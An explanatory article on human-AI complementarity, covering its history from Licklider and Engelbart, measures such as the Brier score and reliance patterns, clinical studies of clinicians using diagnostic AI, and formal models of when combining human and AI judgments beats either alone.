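# Human-AI complementarity: when machines improve human judgment

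## Two directions of help between people and machines

Human-AI complementarity occurs when a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system reach better judgments together than either would alone. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study it wherever a judgment can later prove right or wrong, such as a diagnosis, a loan decision or an election forecast. Researchers hope that people and machines make different mistakes, so that each can correct some of the other's. Whether that happens depends a good deal on how work passes between them, which can be from person to machine or from machine to person.

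Suppose a company wants to know the probability that a central bank will raise interest rates by June. It could ask two hundred forecasters for their estimates every week and feed the answers to an algorithm, which gives more weight to people with good records and publishes a single number, say 64%. Here people help the machine, because the algorithm produces the final forecast and a better human estimate matters only so far as it improves that forecast. Now suppose an analyst at a bank faces the same question. The analyst sees a model's estimate of 64%, perhaps with reasons, and then submits their own probability. In this case the machine helps a person, who may copy the model's estimate, ignore it or move part of the way towards it.

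Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, distinguish the two arrangements by who controls the decision. They reserve "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the machine decides and people supply labels, corrections or advice. They propose "AI-in-the-loop" for systems in which a person decides with a machine's support, and complain that researchers often use the older term for both. In one of their logistics examples, software forecasts shipping costs from past data and a manager corrects its mistakes. In another, software estimates stock levels and reorder points, and a manager chooses what to buy. The shipping system can be tested mainly by the accuracy of the software's forecasts. A test of the purchasing system has to measure the manager's decisions, because an accurate stock estimate is useless if the manager misreads or disregards it.

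### From symbiosis to crowd labour and back

Recent calls for AI that strengthens human thinking are partly a return to an older goal, because the founders of interactive computing wanted much the same thing.

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, compared the partnership he hoped for to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other. His evidence was a small study from 1957, in which he tracked how he spent his own working hours. He found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, which meant looking for information, calculating and plotting graphs. Licklider admitted that observing only himself was weak evidence, but the study explains the division of labour he proposed. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and the computer would do the clerical work in between.

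Licklider also described the opposite arrangement, in which people help the machine. In some of the large computer-centred control systems of his day, engineers had automated what they could and left the rest to operators, who were "there more to help than to be helped". He did not expect the partnership he proposed to last for ever. He conceded that machines might in time outdo the brain at most of its functions, and said the interim could be ten years or five hundred.

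Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) turned the ambition into an engineering programme. It defines augmentation as raising a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. Its example is an architect at a screen three feet across, who decides what to build on a steep hillside. A computer, which Engelbart called the "clerk", redraws the excavation as the architect changes it, looks up catalogue data, and works out that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

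The internet later made it practical for people to help machines. Computers of the early 2000s could not reliably tell what a photograph showed, so the ESP Game, an online game that opened in 2003, used people to label pictures. It showed two strangers the same picture and gave them points when both typed the same word, which became a label for the picture. Computer scientists named this approach human computation, in which people act as processors for the parts of a problem that a program cannot yet handle. Amazon (2005) used the idea to build Mechanical Turk, a marketplace through which programs hand small tasks to people. In its announcement, the company noted that we usually imagine a person making the request and a computer doing the work, and asked, "What if this process were reversed"? It called what the service offered "Artificial Artificial Intelligence".

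ImageNet, a collection of some 15 million labelled images used to train and test vision systems, relied on 49,000 crowd workers from 167 countries between 2007 and 2010. Its creators preferred people because a machine-labelled dataset can only match the best algorithm of the time, while human labels can train machines to do things that no existing algorithm can.

Several authors have since argued for returning to Engelbart's aim. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017) contrasts his programme with an AI field focused on "complete outsourcing of intellectual tasks to machines", and proposes using machine-learning models to build new tools for thought. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, also starts from Engelbart, warns against treating AI as an "answer machine", and prefers tools that set out evidence and trade-offs and leave the conclusion to the person. A review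 by Tong (2026), *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces this line of thought from Engelbart to the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who wants designers to put people back at the centre and treat AI as a powerful tool instead of a teammate.

In 1960, Licklider foresaw computers that suggest a course of action, but he gave them a secondary role in such matters and left the evaluation to people. Today a model can supply the evaluation itself, as a probability, a diagnosis or a finished argument. People still have to think about a plotted graph, but they may only have to accept an answer, and it is then unclear what they add.

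### Augmentation or automation

In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) makes the economic case for machines that help people instead of imitating them. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine succeeds if its answers are indistinguishable from a human's.

Part of the argument is that building machines to copy what people already do forgoes the gains from new goods and services. If an inventor 3,500 years ago had built machines that did every job then known to the Greeks, from herding sheep to bloodletting, the Greeks would have gained a life of leisure, but their medicine would still have relied on bloodletting. Most of the value that economies have created since ancient times comes from new goods and services, which also create new tasks. Brynjolfsson cites an estimate that 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in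 1940.

Brynjolfsson also argues that workers keep more power when machines assist them, because they remain necessary and can bargain for a share of the proceeds. Workers who are replaced depend on whoever controls the machines. He still expects markets to favour replacement, because swapping a machine into an existing task is simpler than redesigning the work and the US taxes wages more heavily than capital.

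Brynjolfsson grants that automation also raises productivity, which leaves his argument open to a strong reply. If a machine alone does a task better than a person does, with or without the machine's help, keeping the person in the task makes the result worse. This harms people such as the patient whose tumour goes unnoticed or the borrower who is wrongly refused a loan. A society that worries about wages could let the machine decide and redistribute the gains.

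*The Turing Trap* contains two answers to this. The first is that people whose work nobody needs are badly placed to insist on redistribution. The second is that a job is more than one task. Even if AI reads mammograms better than a radiologist, the radiologist's job includes 26 other tasks, such as comforting a worried patient. Brynjolfsson adds that his 2018 research with two colleagues found no occupation among 950 in which machine learning could do everything. AI has advanced so far since then that the count is a poor guide to the present, but the distinction between a task and a job still limits where the reply applies. The distinction does not refute the reply for a single judgment that someone can score. If the machine does better alone on such a judgment, which researchers can measure, then it should decide, at least on grounds of accuracy.

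### Three measurements, two comparisons

To measure complementarity, we need to know how well the human does alone, how well the AI does alone, and how good the joint decision is, meaning the final judgment someone makes once both assessments are available. Suppose the human alone is right in 70% of cases, the AI alone in 80%, and the joint decision in 76%.

Human augmentation means that a person does better with the AI than without it. Complementarity, which many papers call synergy, means that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The example shows augmentation without complementarity, because the AI's help improves the person's result by six percentage points but the joint result is still four points below the AI's. A joint result of 83% would have counted as both.

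Other writers use these words more loosely. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) presents augmentation as the design principle that AI should enhance people's capabilities and not replace or diminish them. A product could follow that principle without making its users more accurate. Brynjolfsson calls machines complements when they enable people to do things they never could before. His claim is about labour markets and does not establish whether a person and a machine together outperform the better of the two on a given task.

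Which comparison matters depends on who could make the decision. If a human must decide, because the law requires a doctor's signature or because no one would accept a verdict from software, the comparison is between 76% with the AI's help and 70% without it, and the AI is worth having. If the AI could decide alone, the comparison is between 76% with a person involved and 80% without one, so the person lowers accuracy by four points and adds a salary. An organisation should know this, though it may still want a person to answer for the decision or to handle cases that nobody foresaw.

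When the human is stronger than the AI, the two comparisons are the same, because the human is the better of the two. They differ when the AI is stronger, and the difference can grow as the AI improves. If the AI in the example improves from 80% to 90% and the joint decision improves from 76% to 84%, augmentation grows from six points to fourteen. The shortfall against the AI also grows, from four points to six, so a vendor and a critic could both cite the result accurately.

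Percentages also don't show which cases went right. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) therefore treats the human's unaided judgment, the AI's judgment, the final decision and the truth as separate quantities to record for every case. Each of the three judgments is either right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. These include a person who was right at first but adopted the AI's wrong answer, and a person who was wrong at first but was corrected by the AI. An experiment that reports only the final 76% does not show how often each occurred.

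### Scores for forecasts and for collections of studies

"Right" and "wrong" are too coarse for forecasts, because a good forecaster gives a probability. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose the analyst alone puts a rate rise at 60%, the model puts it at 80%, and the analyst settles on 70% after seeing the model's figure. If the bank raises rates, the analyst's first estimate scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, the model's scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and the joint forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. This is again augmentation without complementarity, because the joint forecast is better than the analyst's but worse than the model's.

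If the bank had left rates alone, the same three forecasts would have scored 0.36, 0.64 and 0.49, and the unaided analyst would have scored best. One question therefore shows very little, so researchers average the score over many. A useful benchmark is a forecaster who knows nothing and always answers 50%, which scores 0.25 every time. Some researchers add the squared gaps for both the event and its absence, which doubles every score, so figures from different studies are directly comparable only if they use the same version.

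Experiments on diagnosis, writing and forecasting use different scales, so reviewers need a common one to pool the results. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread of individual results), with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means that one group's average is half a standard deviation above the other's.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a review of experiments with generative AI that AI agents keep up to date, reports that people with AI scored 0.53 higher on this scale than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone. The first figure rests on 1,955 comparisons and the second on only 171, because few of the experiments also tested the AI by itself. Most of this literature can therefore measure augmentation but not complementarity. In the same team's earlier review,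 *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), joint decisions were worse than those of the better party alone when that party was the AI (g of −0.53) and better when it was the human (0.39). The premise of the reply to Brynjolfsson therefore held on average in the studies where it would matter, but an average over such varied tasks doesn't show whether it holds for a particular one.

### Better output and a more capable person

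A person can produce better work with an AI without becoming better at the work. Engelbart attributed amplified intelligence to the whole system of a trained person, tools, language and methods, and said he was not trying to increase native human intelligence. To show how much writing depends on tools, he and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. The writing was slower and less precise, although the writer knew as much as before. A good tool raises output in the same way that the brick lowered it, so the gain may disappear when the tool is taken away.

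Some designers also hope that people will learn from AI tools. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* describes a type design tool in which a user picks examples of bold and ordinary fonts, and a model infers from them how to make any other font bolder. The model has learned rules that expert designers follow, such as keeping the enclosed space in a capital "A" open as the strokes thicken. The essay suggests that users will absorb such operations and begin to use them in their own thinking. If they do, they should keep part of the benefit when they work without the software.

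Testing that prediction takes a fourth measurement. The person who scores 70% alone and 76% with the AI would be tested alone again after six months of working with it. A score of 74% would mean that the person had learned something from the AI, 70% that the gain depended on having the AI, and 66% that unaided skill had declined from disuse. The score with the AI could be 76% in all three cases. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their pooled estimates do not establish how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skill. An employer who will always have the AI available might not mind a fall to 66%, but it matters more if the employer also relies on that person to notice when the AI is wrong.

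## Theory: which errors each side must correct

Whether a person and an AI together beat either alone depends on how often the person accepts the AI's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong.

### Counting refusals and adoptions

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Andrea Campagner, Federico Cabitza and Vincenzo Crupi count eight patterns of right and wrong judgments, called reliance patterns, for yes-or-no questions such as whether a scan shows a lesion. The table lists the patterns, and its last column divides 100 invented cases among them. The person alone is right in 70 of these cases and the AI in 80.

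| Human's first judgment | AI's advice | Final decision | What the person did | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | kept a shared right answer | 60 |
| right | right | wrong | abandoned a shared right answer | 0 |
| right | wrong | right | refused wrong advice | 6 |
| right | wrong | wrong | adopted wrong advice | 4 |
| wrong | right | right | adopted right advice | 17 |
| wrong | right | wrong | refused right advice | 3 |
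| wrong | wrong | right | repaired a shared mistake | 0 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | kept a shared mistake | 10 |

Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. The person in the table does some of each.

We assume for now that the person never changes an answer on which both sides agree, so two rows have no cases. The final decision is then right in 60 + 6 + 17 = 83 cases, and the AI alone is right in 60 + 17 + 3 = 80. The 60 and the 17 appear in both sums, so the pair's lead over the AI is 6 − 3, the correct refusals minus the wrong ones. The person alone is right in 60 + 6 + 4 = 70 cases, so the pair's lead over the person is 17 − 4, the helpful adoptions minus the harmful ones. Complementarity requires both leads to be positive.

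Now suppose the person correctly refuses the AI's answer in only 2 of the 10 cases where they alone were right, and still wrongly refuses it in 3 others. The pair then scores 79, which is nine points more than the person alone but one point less than the AI alone.

A pair that beats its more accurate member has also beaten the other, so only the refusals need checking when the AI is more accurate, and only the adoptions when the person is. To pass the test for refusals, the person only has to be right more often than wrong when they refuse, even if they miss most of the AI's errors. Someone who accepted the AI's answer in 99 cases, and was right to refuse it in the other one, would score 81.

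Many designers aim instead for "appropriate reliance", in which people accept right advice more often than they reject it, and reject wrong advice more often than they accept it. A person can meet both conditions and still do worse than the AI alone. For example, someone who took 12 of the 20 useful corrections and refused 6 of the 10 harmful ones would score 78, below the AI's 80. Because right advice is more common than wrong advice here, the person loses more correct answers by rejecting two-fifths of the useful corrections (8) than they gain by refusing most of the harmful ones (6).

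People do sometimes change an answer on which both sides agreed. The general condition from Campagner and colleagues therefore requires each of the two leads to exceed the number of shared right answers the person abandons minus the number of shared mistakes the person corrects.

The room for improvement depends on error overlap, which is how often the human and the AI are wrong on the same cases. Suppose that out of 100 cases, the person is wrong on 30, the AI is wrong on 20, and both are wrong on 10. A person who chose the right side in every disagreement would then get 90 right. If all 20 of the AI's errors were instead among the person's 30, the person would never be right where the AI was wrong, so no way of choosing between their answers could get more than 80 right.

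### Broken legs

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked when people should overrule a machine. The biographical article *Paul Meehl* retells his example, in which a statistical formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema. A clinician who knows that the man has just broken his leg, which the formula leaves out, can confidently overrule it. But Meehl argued that mental health professionals rarely have evidence as clear as a broken leg, and so should rarely if ever set aside a valid formula.

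In the terms of the table, a broken leg is a case in which only the human is right. A person can improve on a stronger machine only if such cases exist, but that isn't enough, because people also see broken legs where there are none. Suppose a doctor overrules 60% of an AI's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If the AI is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, the doctor overrules it correctly 12 times and mistakenly 8 times, and the pair beats the AI. If a better AI is wrong in only 5, the same doctor overrules it correctly 3 times and mistakenly 9 or 10 times. The pair now does worse than the AI alone, even though the doctor is just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the AI gives fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones that the doctor might overrule.

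People must therefore be more selective about correcting a better AI. Campagner and colleagues connect this selectiveness with metacognitive sensitivity, which is how closely a person's confidence tracks whether they are right. A doctor who feels equally sure of good and bad hunches can't use that confidence to decide which to act on.

### Why confidence is not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that no formula for settling disagreements between a human's and an AI's stated probabilities is safe in general. This includes averaging the two figures and following whichever side is more confident.

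Their theorem assumes that every forecaster is calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the cases to which a forecaster gives a 70% probability turn out to be positive. The formula uses only these probabilities to produce a yes or a no. Peng and colleagues call a formula reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate forecaster, on any mix of cases. This requirement is much weaker than complementarity. They prove that every reliable formula in effect always follows the same forecaster, except that it may switch to another who is completely certain about a case.

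The following example, built by the method of their proof, shows how averaging can fail. It uses 64 imaginary patients, and the percentages are probabilities that the patient is ill.

| Patients | Truth | Human | AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | healthy | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| 3 | healthy | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| 2 | ill | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| 2 | ill | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| 27 | ill | 100% | 90% | 95% |
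| 27 | ill | 90% | 100% | 95% |

Both sides are perfectly calibrated. The human, for example, gives five patients a 40% chance of being ill, and two of them are; it gives thirty patients a 90% chance, and 27 of them are. If we count anything above 50% as a diagnosis of illness, the human and the AI each misdiagnose five of the 64 patients. Averaging their probabilities misdiagnoses all six healthy patients and no one else. Following the more confident side gives the same result.

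Calibration only describes each forecaster separately. Of all the patients to whom the AI gives a 90% chance of being ill, 90% are ill, but none of those to whom the human gives 40% are. Anyone with a record of both sets of forecasts and the outcomes could learn this. They could then diagnose all 64 patients correctly by using the rule that a patient is healthy whenever the human gives 40% and the AI gives 90%.

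The theorem applies to rules that use both the person's and the AI's probabilities in every case, and these rules still have no guarantee. Campagner and colleagues describe it as being about rules that use only each side's overall accuracy, which would make it a weaker result. Those rules fail for a simpler reason. If we know only that the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 70%, we have no grounds for preferring the person in any particular case, and can do no better than follow the AI throughout.

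Peng and colleagues suggest several ways around this. One is to learn from past cases when each side deserves trust. Another is to use forecasters whose errors are independent, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, where a majority of independent and mostly correct jurors outperforms any one of them. They consider learning more promising, because nobody can guarantee that a doctor and an AI err independently. They also suggest giving one side the decision and letting the other step in only for obvious mistakes, as in Meehl's broken leg example. In the framework of Campagner and colleagues, the final decision can also draw on details of the case that neither probability contains, such as a radiologist noticing that a scan is blurred.

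The theorem also depends on scoring answers as right or wrong. If we score the same 64 patients with the Brier score, the human and the AI each get 0.061 and their average gets 0.047, which is better than both, even though the average does worse on diagnoses. Peng and colleagues note that, under squared error, an average can never do worse than the worse of the two forecasters. This is useful in forecasting, where the final product is usually a probability, but it doesn't guarantee that the average will beat the better forecaster.

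### Where the errors have to fall

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) study how errors must be spread across different kinds of case. In their example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. Doctors alone are off by 0.75 grades on average, and an algorithm by 0.5. Patient records come in two equally common kinds, and doctors can rely on the algorithm more for one kind than the other.

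Suppose the doctor's average error is 1.15 on one kind of record and 0.35 on the other, while the algorithm's is 0.2 and 0.8. A doctor who gives their own judgment a weight of 25% on the first kind and 75% on the second has average errors of 0.44 and 0.46. The overall average of 0.45 is lower than the doctor's 0.75 or the algorithm's 0.5. If the differences are smaller, with errors of 1 and 0.5 for the doctor and 0.35 and 0.65 for the algorithm, the same weights give 0.53, slightly worse than the algorithm alone. With these smaller differences, a doctor who gives more weight to the less accurate judgment on each kind, using weights of 90% and 10%, does worse than either alone, at 0.79.

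Some arrangements can never work in this model. If one side is at least as good on every kind of case, mixing in the other can only add error. A fixed weight fails too, because the combined error is then a fixed mixture of the two average errors and must lie between them. For any number of kinds of case, Donahue and colleagues show that a pair with the stronger algorithm achieves complementarity exactly when

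(H − A) · E[w] < Cov(w, δₐ − δₕ).

Here H and A are the average errors of the human and the algorithm, and w is the weight on the human, which averages E[w]. The δ terms measure how far each partner's error on a given kind of case is above that partner's average. The left side is the error added by giving weight to the weaker partner. The right side is a covariance, which is large when the human gets more weight on cases where the algorithm does unusually badly. In the successful example, the added error is 0.125 and the covariance is 0.175, so the combination improves on the algorithm by 0.05.

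The human and the algorithm don't need opposite strengths. Blurred images may be hard for both, and complementarity is still possible if blur raises one's error much more than the other's. But whenever a pair achieves complementarity in this model, the error on at least one kind of case is no lower than it was with the human alone. In the example, adding the algorithm raises the doctor's error on the second kind of record from 0.35 to 0.46. If those records belong mostly to patients of one sex or ethnic group, the result is unfair to them, because their service gets worse while the average improves.

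All of this assumes that the combined error on each kind of case lies between the human's and the algorithm's, so the weights mix error rates, not forecasts. The Brier scores for the 64 patients show that averaging forecasts can break this assumption. The result about fixed weights therefore doesn't rule out a simple average of two probabilities.

### Differences in information and in capability

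The theory so far takes the differences between human and machine as given. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues trace them to two sources in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (2025). One is information, as when a doctor has talked to the patient and the AI has seen only the scan. The other is capability, since a human and an AI with the same information may process it differently.

Hemmer and colleagues also distinguish the improvement a pair could achieve from the improvement it does achieve. In the 100 cases of the first table, the AI makes 20 errors. The person starts with the right answer in 10 of these, so the pair could correct them just by choosing the right one of their two answers. To correct the other 10, the pair would have to reach an answer that neither had at first. The person correctly refuses the AI's answer in six cases, which achieves 60% of the gain possible from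 choosing, but loses half of that gain by wrongly refusing it in three others.

In an experiment on the role of information, people estimated the prices of 15 houses. An AI model was given each house's address, size and number of rooms, but no photograph. Participants made their own estimate, saw the AI's and then gave a final one. About half of them also had a photograph of the house. The AI's estimates were off by $163,080 on average.

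| | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without photograph | $251,282 | $160,095 |
| With photograph | $200,510 | $148,009 |

Only the people with photographs beat the AI by a statistically significant margin. This is good evidence that private information can make a weaker partner useful, since people with the photograph were much less accurate than the AI when they worked alone. It is weaker evidence about today's AI systems, many of which could look at the photograph themselves.

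To study capability, Hemmer and colleagues asked people to classify distorted pictures from a dataset that Steyvers and colleagues had used. Some participants worked with an ordinary AI, and others with an AI trained partly on human answers so that it would do well on pictures that people find hard. On the 15 pictures in the experiment, each AI alone was wrong 26.7% of the time, and people alone about 30%. People working with the ordinary AI were wrong 24.7% of the time, and those working with the AI trained partly on human answers were wrong 14.6% of the time.

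That is a big difference for two advisers with identical scores, but the researchers had chosen pictures on which the two AIs scored equally and made their errors on different pictures. On the full test set, the complementary AI made more errors than the ordinary one (33.8% against 26.7%). The experiment shows that a low error overlap can matter more than a few points of accuracy, but the size of the effect depends on the selection. People also achieved 89% of the improvement that choosing could offer with the complementary AI, compared with 58% with the ordinary one. Perhaps people spot an adviser's mistakes more easily on pictures that they find easy themselves.

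### Seven clinical studies and the dominance trap

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final diagnosis. The spinal X-ray and colorectal studies used a working AI tool, and the other five simulated one. The last two columns below, calculated from the published counts, show how often clinicians kept their first diagnosis when only they were right, and how often they switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right.

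| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Final | Held firm when right | Took right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |
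| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |

Clinicians became more accurate with the AI in all seven studies, but only the last three show complementarity. In those three, the clinicians were more accurate than the AI to begin with. In the other four, the AI was more accurate to begin with, and wrong refusals outnumbered correct ones.

The paper attributes the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The idea is plausible, but the counts don't fit it well. If the trap were general, it would be a serious problem, because the people best placed to catch an AI's rare errors would stop looking for them. But the AI led by only 3 to 11 percentage points in these four studies, and clinicians didn't defer to it. They kept their own answer in at least 85% of the cases in which they alone were right. They missed complementarity because they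 rejected between 59% and 84% of the AI's correct advice. The knee radiologists accepted 46 of the 284 corrections the AI offered. If they had accepted 93 and changed nothing else, they would have slightly outperformed the AI.

A simpler reading is that these clinicians mostly stuck to their first diagnosis, which does little harm when the human is the better judge and a lot when the AI is. The procedure may have encouraged this, since everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. The ulcerative colitis study fits this reading. Clinicians there rejected about two-thirds of the useful corrections but still did better with the AI than either did alone, because they were more accurate than the AI to begin with.

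None of this refutes the dominance trap. A proper test would vary the AI's accuracy with the same clinicians and cases, and would include an AI with a much larger lead. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a lead that large to cause problems. In its model, complementarity ends once the AI is strong enough to replace the person. This happens sooner when their information overlaps more, partly because of correlation neglect, which is the tendency to treat advice as new evidence when it repeats what one already knows.

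### Is complementarity the right test?

Two recent papers question the measure itself and reach different conclusions. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proposes a stricter benchmark, which compares the pair with whichever side does better on each case rather than with the side that has the better average. In the 100 cases above, this raises the benchmark from 80 to 90, the score of someone who always picks the right side. Choosing between the two answers can then never count as complementarity, because even a perfect chooser only ties with the benchmark.

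Combining two numerical estimates can still give one that is closer to the truth than either. If a house is worth $500,000, the person says $400,000 and the AI says $560,000, the midpoint of $480,000 is closer than both. This can't happen with probabilities of a yes-or-no event, because the outcome counts as 0 or 1 and one of the two forecasts is always at least as close to it as anything in between. Ferrario's benchmark is useful as a ceiling that shows how much more accurate a pair could have been. But it seems too strict as a pass mark, because nobody can know which side is right in each case before the outcome is known. A hospital choosing between an AI and an AI with a doctor can't choose to always follow whichever one is right.

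Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, think instead that researchers ask too much of the concept. They argue that it lacks a clear theoretical basis, and that the differences in information and capability which Hemmer and colleagues describe don't explain how a person and an AI reconcile their answers. Researchers can establish complementarity only once they know the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the AI about a current patient. It also doesn't show whether the joint result is good enough, since a person and an AI who both judge poorly can do better together than either does alone and still do poorly. And because it is a yes-or-no measure, it treats a tiny gain that took hours of work the same as a large one that took little.

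The complaint about timing applies to every measure of accuracy. Surgeons' results, for example, are worth recording even though they come after the operation. The complaint about small gains and the time they take is stronger. Ferrario and colleagues describe a forensic examiner who checks a voice-recognition tool's results. The examiner and the tool usually agree, so the examiner improves accuracy only slightly, while every extra check takes scarce time and can delay a trial.

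Their solution borrows from reliabilism, the view in philosophy that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. On this view, a record of complementarity is evidence that a particular way of working with AI is reliable, which gives a patient or a judge some reason to accept the next answer it produces. Other evidence counts too, such as whether the method meets the standards of its field and whether anyone monitors its errors. Reliability doesn't require complementarity, because a person who always deferred to an AI that never made a mistake would be perfectly reliable, even though no pair could beat that AI.

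They also replace the yes-or-no verdict with a net gain, which is the reduction in error minus the cost of the interaction multiplied by an exchange rate, λ. Suppose the pair that scored 83 against the AI's 80 needed five minutes of a doctor's time per case, or 500 minutes in all. A hospital that wants at least one extra correct diagnosis per 200 minutes would require 2.5, so it would keep the doctor's review for the three it adds. A hospital that wants one per 100 minutes would require five and drop the review. Because the choice of λ can reverse the verdict, Ferrario and colleagues ask anyone who claims an efficient gain to state and defend the rate they used. They add that the evidence weakens when the AI changes or its users learn, so a hospital that installs a new model cannot assume the record it built with the old one still applies.

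## Theory: when advice repeats what the person already knows

Agreement between a person and an AI means less when both have looked at the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that one person in 1,000 has. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. A flag from either one alone raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and if they used unrelated evidence, flags from both raise it to 83%. But if the AI's flag only repeats what the doctor has already seen on the same X-ray, the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who believes the probability is 83% in that case is showing correlation neglect.

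### Counting shared evidence twice

Six researchers at MIT and Northwestern University published the framework in February 2026. It models human and AI knowledge as two sets of signals drawn from a common pool, where each signal is the true answer plus random error. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's signals that the person already has, so it ranges from 0 if all of the advice is new to 1 if all of it is repetition. The person in the model knows the precision of each source (one divided by the error variance) and weights the two accordingly. Their only mistake is to treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know.

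Two simple examples show how much this mistake can matter. In both, every signal has an error variance of 1, and the person averages two signals, one private and one shared with the AI. In the first, the AI averages the shared signal with a private signal of its own. In the second, the AI has only the shared signal.

| Error variance | AI has a private signal too | AI has only the shared signal |
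|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AI alone | 0.5 | 1 |
| Person with AI, treating it as independent | 0.375 | 0.556 |
| Every signal counted once | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| What the person with AI believes | 0.25 | 0.333 |

In the first case the two estimates look equally precise, so the person gives each a weight of one half. The shared signal then has a weight of ½ and each private signal ¼, which gives an error variance of ¼ + 1/16 + 1/16 = 0.375. This is complementarity, even though the person counts the shared signal twice.

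In the second case the person's estimate looks twice as precise as the AI's, so the person gives it a weight of ⅔ and the AI's a weight of ⅓. The shared signal ends up with ⅔ of the total weight and the private one with ⅓. The error variance is therefore 4/9 + 1/9 = 0.556, which is worse than the 0.5 the person would have had without the advice.

In the first case, a person who sees only the two averages cannot reach the ideal of 0.333. The averages are equally good, so the best weighting is one half each, and improving on that requires seeing the separate signals. Correlation neglect therefore does not reduce this person's accuracy, but it makes them overconfident, because they believe their error variance is 0.25.

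### Two thresholds of capability

With no other information to go on, the error variance of a person who neglects overlap is

1/(τ_H + τ_A) + 2λτ_A/(τ_H + τ_A)²,

where τ_H and τ_A are the precision of the human and the AI. The second term is the penalty for overlap. By comparing this with the person's own error variance, 1/τ_H, and the AI's, 1/τ_A, we get two thresholds. Advice improves the person's estimate only if τ_A is above (2λ − 1)τ_H. The AI does better without the person once τ_A is above τ_H(1 + √(1 + 8λ))/4λ. Complementarity exists only between the two, because below the first threshold the person does better alone and above the second the AI does. The table gives both as multiples of the person's own precision.

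| Overlap | Advice helps above | AI should decide alone above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 2.73 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.62 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 1.22 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

A simple example shows where the lower threshold comes from. A person has ten signals, which give an estimate with an error variance of 0.1, and a weak AI has only one. If the AI's signal is new, the variance falls to 0.091. If it repeats one of the person's ten, that signal gets double weight and the variance rises to 0.107. The gain and the loss are about the same size, so weak advice helps on average only if less than about half of it is repetition. A somewhat stronger AI that only repeats the person's signals does more damage, up to a variance of 0.112 when it repeats three of them. The damage comes from giving some signals more weight than others, so it shrinks as the AI repeats more than three. An AI that repeated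 all ten would double every weight and leave the estimate unchanged.

The upper threshold has a similar explanation. Suppose the AI has twenty signals, including nine of the person's ten. On its own, the AI has an error variance of 0.05. Adding the person's one new signal and counting all 21 signals once would lower this to 0.048. But the person also counts the nine shared signals a second time, which raises the variance to 0.053, so the combined answer is worse than the AI's alone even though the person knows something useful.

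More overlap moves the two thresholds towards each other. The advice contains fewer new signals to offset the distortion, so the AI has to be stronger before its advice helps. The person also has less information that a strong AI lacks, so the AI alone outperforms the pair at a lower level of strength.

The interval closes at a lower overlap when the person also has useful background knowledge, such as how common a disease is. If that knowledge is as informative as the person's own evidence, complementarity becomes impossible above 75% overlap. Because they double-count, people become too sure of the evidence and move too far from the base rate. With 90% overlap and an AI as precise as the person, the pair has an error variance of 0.533, which is worse than the 0.5 each has alone.

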